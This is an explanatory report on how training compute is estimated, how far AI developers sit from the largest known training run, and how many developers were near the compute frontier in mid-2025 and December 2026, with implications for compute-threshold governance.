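# How many developers can train AI models near the compute frontier, and why the number matters for governance

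## Training compute and what it means to be able to train a model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to produce one AI model. The compute frontier is the largest total yet used for a single model, and it has grown about four- or fivefold a year. Few organisations work near it, and their exact number depends partly on chips and money and partly on what one chooses to count.

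### Training runs and FLOP

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. To train the model, the developer passes text through it as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. The predictions become good as this process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

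A training run is the whole process that produces one model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on a family of models from Facebook's owner Meta, divides it into two stages. Pre-training trains the model at massive scale to predict the next token. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Pre-training has usually taken nearly all the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that one main part of post-training for the largest Llama 3 model used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. But the balance is shifting, and the study puts post-training's share at roughly 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

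Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Fortune (2025), writing about a limit on the size of Microsoft's models, described the unit first as calculations per second and then, a sentence later, as an approximation of cumulative computing power. Chip capacity is usually counted in Nvidia H100s, each of which peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second.

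### Six times parameters times tokens

For an ordinary language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. To process the token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Tracing the error back through the model takes about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, already tripled the initial count to include this backward step. It left out attention, which relates each token to the others in a text, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute.

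Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. Erben and colleagues used a more detailed calculation that accounts for long texts and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. An error of 6% hardly matters when developers' training compute differs by factors of three or ten.

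Using the wrong parameter count causes a much larger error. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also follows this convention. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* has one trillion parameters in total, of which 35 billion are active. Microsoft AI (2026) reports pre-training it on 30 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. Counting all one trillion parameters would make the estimate nearly thirty times too high.

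Many developers now keep both numbers secret. Analysts can then estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for that fraction. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of peak speed, they would need a little over two months to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a normal length for a large run. Across 23 models where both methods were possible, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Published compute figures are therefore reliable only to within about a factor of two.

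These totals conventionally leave out trial runs and abandoned attempts. Erben and colleagues recommend this because such experiments add more to general knowledge than to any one model. But the experiments need chips too, so the totals understate the compute a developer needs to train a large model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI development, repeats an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer with only enough chips for the final run could not do this experimental work, and so would probably not know how to use the chips well.

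### Why compute became the yardstick

Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, though the link is loose for any single skill. Larger training runs produce models that predict text better, and this holds across the 231 language models in a dataset that Erben and colleagues reproduce. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to greater scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

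Compute can also be estimated before training, because developers have to budget for it in advance, whereas testing a model has to wait until it exists and counting its users has to wait until its release. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before pre-training begins whether a run will cross a given compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists early estimation among the strengths of compute as a measure, along with fairly authoritative methods of calculation and the possibility that the data centre's operator could check the figure. The report still supports using compute only as an initial filter, an easy way to find the developers who deserve a closer look.

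The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. A compute threshold therefore applies mostly to organisations with a great deal of money.

### How fast the frontier moves

The usual figure for growth in training compute, four to five times a year, comes from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. It found that compute grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, and 5.3-fold a year for models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. Growth for the top-ten models appeared to slow to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI checked the four-to-five-times rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and appeared in May 2020. At that rate, the largest model would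 use 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 by December 2023. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, which appeared that March, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, which appeared that December, used 5 × 10^25.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 dashboard. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the largest training run today would use a tenth as much compute as the largest run about 17 months later. At fourfold growth, it would take 20 months to reach that gap. So a developer that trains one enormous model and then pauses does not stay near the frontier for long.

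Training compute may not keep growing at this pace. Developers have reached it by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and that runs beyond roughly nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027, though developers could compensate by using still more chips. The recent data are also thin. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that it has limited information on closed frontier models after early 2025.

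### Models are not developers

Most published counts are of models, and one developer can release several large models in a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the six-times rule, training them took roughly 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 therefore adds three entries to a list of models above 10^23 FLOP and one to a list of models above 10^25, although all three models come from a single developer.

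Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and noted that Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models at that scale. They wrote that it would be useful to know how many organisations could build such models, but the question was outside the scope of their project.

Converting a count of models into a count of developers requires an assumption about how many models each developer trains. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reason from the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's total training compute that goes to the biggest run. If that run uses 50% of the total, at most two developers can have trained a model at that scale; if it uses 5%, the maximum is 20. These figures assume that no developer trains two such models, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If each developer trains two, the maximum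 of 20 falls to ten. Even then, ten is only an upper limit, because the remaining compute may have gone into hundreds of small models.

The definition of a "developer" is also unclear. Google and DeepMind were counted separately until Google merged its AI teams in April 2023, which lowered the count by one without reducing the number of chips. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX.

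### Three meanings of "can train"

In the strictest sense, a developer can train a model of a given size only if it has already released one. The evidence for this is public or can at least be estimated, and a release proves that the developer had the skill as well as the hardware. But a release reflects what the developer could do months earlier, when the training run began. This definition also misses models that developers have kept to themselves, and Rahman and colleagues say they do not know how many unannounced models there are.

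In a looser sense, a developer can train a model if it controls enough chips now, whether it owns or rents them. Epoch AI's central estimates of the capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 615,000 H100 chips for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million for OpenAI. Even the smallest is more than 37 times the capacity of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. A list based on ownership would be different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Some of the capacity a developer controls may also be unavailable for training, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to answering its users.

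Under the loosest meaning, an organisation can train a model if it could rent or buy enough chips. A good deal of compute is available to rent. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of a second site. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 1 alone could match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 operations, in about seven weeks. A lease can therefore supply enough compute for a frontier-scale run, but this one cost up to $15 billion a year, and the tenant was already a leading developer. Building one of the largest data centres instead would take about two years. The number of organisations that count under this meaning therefore depends on how much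 money and time one allows, and it is much smaller for a run that has to start next month than for one that can start in 2029.

Whether Microsoft counts as able to train near the frontier depends on the measure used. Until late 2025, Fortune reported, its agreement with OpenAI capped the size of the models it could train, so one of the richest technology companies in the world could not train at the frontier for reasons unrelated to hardware. In a search for models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI listed Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among the developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training. But MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released after the cap ended, used well under 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, so Microsoft is not near the frontier if judged by that model. It clearly qualifies if judged by its resources alone, and probably does if judged by its chips, although Epoch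 AI says it knows little about how much computing capacity Microsoft gives its own model developers.

### Why the number matters

Governments want to know how many of these developers there are because they have to staff the offices that will check them. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models its rules cover may lack the capacity to enforce them, or may burden far more organisations than it meant to. Erben and colleagues would set a compute threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which works only if someone keeps count. Researchers use the number in arguments about whether rivals cut corners on safety, whether they could agree to slow down, and how much power a few of them might gain.

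## Measuring distance from the largest training run

Anyone who counts near-frontier developers first has to say how near is near enough. A convenient measure is the ratio between the largest known training run and the run in question, written as a base-10 logarithm:

distance = log10(C_max / C)

A training run's distance from the frontier is log10(C_max/C), where C is the run's compute and C_max is the compute of the largest run known on a given date. The unit is orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A model trained with a tenth of the frontier's compute is 1 OOM away, and a model trained with a third of it is about 0.5 OOM away. A logarithm is useful because both growth and error in this field are multiplicative. Underestimating a model's compute by a factor of three makes it look 0.48 OOM farther away than it is, whether the model is large or small.

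Kumar and Manning make the same comparison with their "frontier-connected thresholds," which they define relative to the largest training run at any given time. Epoch AI uses "frontier" more loosely, for any model that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A developer's distance from the largest run is measured using its largest model, which is not always its newest.

### The largest run on record

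OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data reported this figure on 2 December 2026, using Epoch AI's database. Before Astra, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The distances below use Astra as the frontier. The compute figures for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

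| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Astra's compute as a multiple | Distance (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6.3 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 15 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45 | 1.65 |

OpenAI has said little about the run. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company called it its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, at a site in Texas. The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwell chips, which each peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would need about three and a half months to reach 9.4 × 10^26 operations, so the estimate is plausible. But the chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If OpenAI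 used those throughout, the chips would have performed nearly 2 × 10^27 operations in the same time.

Some outside observers think another company has already completed a larger training run. One guess puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the most likely example. Running 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed would reach that total. These inputs are also guesses, so the calculation is evidence only that such a run was possible. If it did happen, every distance in the table would rise by 0.14, and Claude Opus 4 would be at 0.94, just within one order of magnitude.

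Missing data make it hard to rule such a run out. Epoch AI classes 1,102 models as notable, for example because they set a new state of the art or had many users. Our World in Data reports that about half of them have no compute figure, and that many of those are the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be absent from the top seven because its runs were smaller, or only because nobody has a figure for them.

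### Distance as time

If the compute frontier grows by a factor g each year, a distance converts into years as follows:

lag in years = distance / log10(g)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a gap of one order of magnitude equals about 1.4 years of growth. At that rate, Claude Opus 4 is about 1.1 years behind Astra and GPT-4 is about 2.4 years behind.

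GPT-4 came out about three and a half years before Astra, a longer gap than the trend implies, because the record has grown more slowly than the trend. A 45-fold rise over that period is about threefold a year. Epoch AI fits its fivefold rate to the five largest models at any time since 2020, so that rate covers more models and a longer period. Developers also changed what they spent compute on. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An undisclosed larger run would also make the record's growth look slower than it was. At threefold annual growth, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 2.1 years, longer than at fivefold growth, so any lag in years should be reported with the growth rate used to calculate it.

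The future growth rate of training compute is also uncertain because it depends on data centre capacity and the length of training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Combined with longer runs, this would support growth in training compute of about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI expects, with 90% confidence, that runs will stop lengthening between August 2025 and September 2029. Growth at a single site would then fall to 3.3-fold a year, and training compute would take nearly two years to increase tenfold, unless developers spread their runs over several sites.

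Distances also drift when developers grow at different rates. Suppose that the leader's largest run grows by a factor g_L each year and a follower's by g_F. After t years:

new distance = old distance + t × log10(g_L / g_F)

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. As an illustration, if training runs grew in step with spending and Anthropic started half an order of magnitude behind OpenAI, the gap would shrink by about an eighth of an order of magnitude a year (log₁₀ of 3/4 is about −0.125) and close in four years. If the growth rates were reversed, Anthropic would be a full order of magnitude behind after the same period. Spending is an imperfect guide to the size of training runs because it also covers the compute used to answer users. Falling chip prices matter less because they help both companies and largely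 cancel out of the ratio.

Modest differences in growth therefore take years to push a developer past a threshold. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that starts at Grok 4's distance from the frontier and grows threefold a year stays within one order of magnitude for a little over three years. A developer that stops training altogether falls behind by another 0.7 orders of magnitude each year and drops out of that range in about a year.

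The formula describes smooth growth, but the frontier moves in jumps. When Grok 4 was the largest known run, GPT-4.5 was 0.89 orders of magnitude below the frontier. Astra then increased every other model's distance by 0.27, which put GPT-4.5 outside the one-order band. OpenAI stayed in the band because it developed Astra. A new largest run can therefore reduce the number of models in the band without changing the number of developers.

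### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

When a developer publishes its training compute, analysts use that figure. Otherwise they prefer to count operations, which requires knowing the model's design and the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, works through the count for the original transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and whose design underlies modern language models. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 operations to process one token. Tripling that to include the backward step, then multiplying by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 batches, gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The six-times rule, applied to all 213 million parameters, would give 9.6 × 10^18. That is too high because nearly a third of the parameters are in lookup tables, which the model reads from without multiplying. In today's much larger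 models, such tables hold a small share of the parameters, so the rule works well.

When analysts don't know a model's design, they estimate its training compute from the hardware, and they often have to guess some details. For a 2020 image model, OpenAI disclosed only that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 30% of peak speed, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The assumed number format can matter more than the assumed speed. Developers reported training MedBERT, a medical language model, for a week on one V100, but they didn't report the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.

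News reports also contain errors. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives Astra's hardware as 100,000 GPUs in the headline but 100,000 server racks in the text. A rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so an analyst who relied on the text would overestimate Astra's compute by a factor of 72.

Training compute can also be estimated from a training budget. Dividing the budget by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large, a French model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its known cost and a cloud provider's prices. Often the budget is known only roughly. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a 2025 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. Epoch AI used comments like this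 to derive a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

Cost estimates also cast doubt on the compute figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI uses a rough $200 million for its pre-training and around $500 million for the training of Grok 4. If a dollar bought the same amount of compute in both cases, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the figure in Epoch AI's list. The model would then be 0.67 orders of magnitude below the largest training run instead of 1.17, which would put it within one order of magnitude.

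When no better evidence is available, analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute was known. It then read the unknown model's compute off each curve and took the median. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of one known model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a true value of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value.

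The method did decently on the models in the test, but it is harder to apply to the leading models of 2026. Astra's estimated compute is about 25 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, so the curves would have to extend far beyond the data. Training methods also improve, so a newer model can earn a high score with less compute than an older model needed. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which the method would probably have overstated. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when they answer. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude estimates made this way when they study whether compute predicts ability, because the estimates are themselves based on ability.

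### What the errors do to a count

Epoch AI labels each record by how certain its numbers are. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts the database, explains the labels as 90% confidence intervals. A figure based on a detailed technical paper is labelled "confident", meaning it is accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction. One based on a detailed leak is "likely" (a factor of 10), and one based on a comparison with models of similar ability is "speculative" (a factor of 31). The label reflects the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and training data), so analysts sometimes know the compute more precisely than the label suggests.

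These bands are wide compared with the distances at issue. For example, a model with an estimated distance of 0.8 and a "likely" label has only about a 63% chance of being within one order of magnitude of the frontier, assuming that the frontier is known exactly and the error in the logarithm is normally distributed. Under those assumptions, a 90% band of plus or minus 1 OOM implies a standard deviation of 0.61 (1/1.645), which puts the one-order threshold a third of a standard deviation above the estimate. The 63% includes a 9% chance that the model is larger than the supposed frontier. Ruling that out lowers the figure to 59%.

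The same calculation for other distances and labels gives these chances of lying within one order of magnitude:

| Estimated distance (OOM) | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 99% | 88% | 79% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 63% | 59% |
| 1.17 | 28% | 39% | 43% |
| 1.65 | 1% | 14% | 24% |

Claude Opus 4 belongs in the last column of the second row because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for the model speculative. Epoch AI concluded that the model probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, reasoning that it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Those limits correspond to distances of 1.27 and 0.67, which fall on either side of the line.

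A count based on central estimates treats every chance above 50% as a certainty and every chance below it as zero. Ten models with an estimated distance of 1.3 and a "likely" label would add nothing to such a count, although about three of them would probably belong in it. A developer qualifies if at least one of its models is within the cutoff, so a developer with two models at an estimated distance of 0.8 has an 86% chance of qualifying if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The errors are rarely independent, because analysts tend to base both estimates on the same guesses about the developer's chips, so the true chance is between 63% and 86%.

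An error in the estimate of the frontier run's compute changes every model's distance from it. If Astra used three times its estimated compute, Grok 4 is 0.75 orders of magnitude below it and Claude Opus 4 is 1.27 below. If Astra used a third of its estimate, Grok 4 becomes the largest known run, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 are both within one order of magnitude of it. A good count would give a range for the frontier as well as for each model.

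### What belongs in the total

Even with perfect information, anyone measuring this distance would have to make some choices, and the largest concerns reinforcement learning after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Epoch AI writes that around September 2024, researchers developed techniques that made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. It roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance.

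OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks although it very likely used less training compute. OpenAI's newest model was therefore farther from the compute frontier than its previous one, even though the company's projected spending on research compute had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Looking only at GPT-5's training compute would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI was falling behind. Epoch AI argued at the time that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, and it did.

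Post-training compute could not stay negligible for long. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months. Once the two stages are equal, leaving out post-training halves a model's measured compute and adds 0.3 OOM to its distance from the largest run. That can change the result for a borderline model, but not for a distant one. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is about 2.2 OOM from Astra on pre-training alone, and doubling its compute would still leave it 1.9 OOM away.

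Descriptions of the database differ on whether training compute includes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model. Our World in Data repeats a definition that counts both pre-training and fine-tuning, while Epoch AI's documentation lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The difference hardly mattered when fine-tuning took 1% of the total. It could be substantial for a reasoning model, so anyone comparing two models should check that both figures cover the same stages.

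Reused base models can make a developer look closer to the frontier than it is. When a developer builds a new model from a pre-trained one, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train both. This makes sense for describing the new model, whose abilities depend on all the training behind it. But a small company that adapted Llama 3.1 405B would be credited with Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and appear 1.4 OOM from the frontier, though it had paid only for the adaptation. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP by not counting variants of the same base model separately. A count of developers should likewise credit the base run only to the organisation that carried it out.

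Some small models are trained on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token, whereas training the model took nearly 50 times as many. Counting the compute used to generate the data seems reasonable, since the developer needs chips for it. Counting the larger model's training would credit the same run to every developer that used the larger model's output, including those that only paid for access.

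Unfinished and unreleased models can distort the frontier. Epoch AI listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the model was still in training, because Meta had disclosed enough to support an estimate. A secret run of the same size would not have appeared. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold after Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety rules. A run that has not happened should not count towards C_max, but this one may happen soon. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for whatever follows Astra. If those GPUs ran for as long and as efficiently as Astra's chips, the largest run would be four times its current size, and the distance of every existing model would increase by 0.6.

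## Counting developers by the models they have released

The strictest way to count developers is by the models they have already produced. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP contained 33 models from 12 organisations, but only five of those organisations had trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

### How Epoch AI searched

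Few developers announce that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI had to look for candidates. It checked the top of benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It also went through recent releases from seven leading AI companies it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It looked more briefly at other organisations already in its database.

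It used test scores to find lesser-known developers. It took three models known to be above the line (the original GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection) and looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of them. For Chinese developers, it used two China-focused leaderboards and examined every model that ranked above those known to fall just short of the line, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated the training compute of each candidate.

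Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had plenty of compute, so Epoch AI included both models in its list. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale of training compute.

This method finds models that are both large and good. A large model that performed badly could be missing from the leaderboards if it came from an obscure developer. The count also depends on what qualifies as a release. Axios reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, so a count of publicly available models would have temporarily left out the largest known training run.

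### From 33 models to 12 developers

OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half of the total. Meta, xAI, Inflection, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu have two each. ByteDance, Nvidia, the Chinese technology company Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each. Microsoft has none, although it was one of the seven companies whose releases Epoch AI reviewed in full.

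The largest run on the list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's largest was Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, so Anthropic's distance was log10(4.6/1.5), or 0.49 orders of magnitude. The same calculation for all 12 developers gives:

| Developer | Largest model with an estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Distance from Grok-3 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 0 |
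| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.86 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 0.95 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.96 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.11 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.34 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.41 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.62 |
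| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.62 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.66 |

In mid-2025, two developers were within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, five were within one order, and nine were within one and a half. The list can't be used to count developers much further below the largest run, because its cutoff of 10^25 FLOP is only 1.66 orders of magnitude below Grok-3.

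### The doubtful cases

Several developers clear a cutoff by much less than the margin of error in their training compute estimates, so they may fall below it. A model needed 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP to be within half an order of magnitude of Grok-3, and Claude Opus 4 is about 3% above that. Google and Meta are 9% and 13% above the cutoff for being within one order of magnitude, which is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

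Anthropic is fairly certain to be within one order of magnitude of Grok-3, because even the low end of Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 is only 0.96 orders of magnitude away. The high end is 0.36 away. OpenAI may have been closer than the table shows. If GPT-4.5 used the 2 × 10^26 FLOP estimated from its reported cost, OpenAI was 0.36 orders of magnitude from Grok-3, and three developers were within half an order.

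Meta qualifies only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made its list. Meta's largest finished model, Llama 3.1 405B, used 1.08 orders of magnitude less training compute than Grok-3, so counting only finished models leaves four developers within one order of magnitude of Grok-3 instead of five.

Google's figure is for a model from December 2023. Epoch AI lists five newer Google models, but four of them have no compute estimate, only a judgement that they exceed 10^25 FLOP. The same is true of four OpenAI models. The missing estimates don't change the number of developers on the list, since both companies are already on it, but either company could have been closer to the frontier than its available estimates suggest.

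Zhipu could fall on either side of the one-order cutoff. Epoch AI inferred the compute of GLM-4-Plus from its benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests. An error of that size would put Zhipu either 0.76 or 1.45 orders of magnitude below Grok-3, depending on its direction. A fair range for the number of developers within one order of magnitude of Grok-3 in mid-2025 is therefore three to six: xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and possibly Google, Meta and Zhipu.

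The total of 12 is also uncertain. Inflection reported that Inflection-2 used 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the threshold, and Aramco's and Huawei's models are only 10% above it. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Some of these, such as ByteDance's video model Seedance, come from developers already on the list, but others, such as Kuaishou's video model Kling, would add a new developer. These 22 models are unlikely to affect the count of near-frontier developers, because a model would need at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to be within one order of magnitude of Grok-3.

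### Who had entered or left by December 2026

xAI's next model, Grok 4, used only 9% more compute than Grok-3 on the estimates from Epoch AI. That was still enough to push Anthropic to 0.52 and leave xAI as the only developer within half an order of magnitude. It also put Google exactly on the one-order cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, with about twice Grok-3's compute, then took the record in September 2026. This added 0.31 to every distance in the table for developers that had not trained a larger model.

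OpenAI has gone from 0.86 orders of magnitude behind the leader in training compute to being the leader. Grok 4 puts xAI 0.27 orders of magnitude behind. Anthropic is 0.80 behind if Claude Opus 4 is still its largest training run, which is doubtful. Zhipu is 1.42 behind. ByteDance, Mistral and Nvidia are now 1.58, 1.65 and 1.72 behind, so they are no longer within 1.5 orders of magnitude of the leader.

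Google and Meta are harder to place. Based on their mid-2025 figures, they would be 1.27 and 1.26 orders of magnitude from Astra. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI hold all of the top seven places in Our World in Data's December ranking. If that ranking still includes the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, Google and Meta must each have a model above it, which puts both within 0.80 orders of magnitude of Astra.

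The other possibility is that the ranking no longer includes the speculative figures for Anthropic's models. Older models could then make up nearly all of the top seven: Astra, Grok 4, Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. In that case, the ranking has no new information about Google or Meta, and neither has a known model within one order of magnitude.

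| Distance from the largest run | Mid-2025 (Grok-3) | December 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 OOM | 2: xAI, Anthropic | 2: OpenAI, xAI (up to 4 with Google and Meta) |
| Within 1 OOM | 5: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | 3: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic (up to 5 with Google and Meta) |
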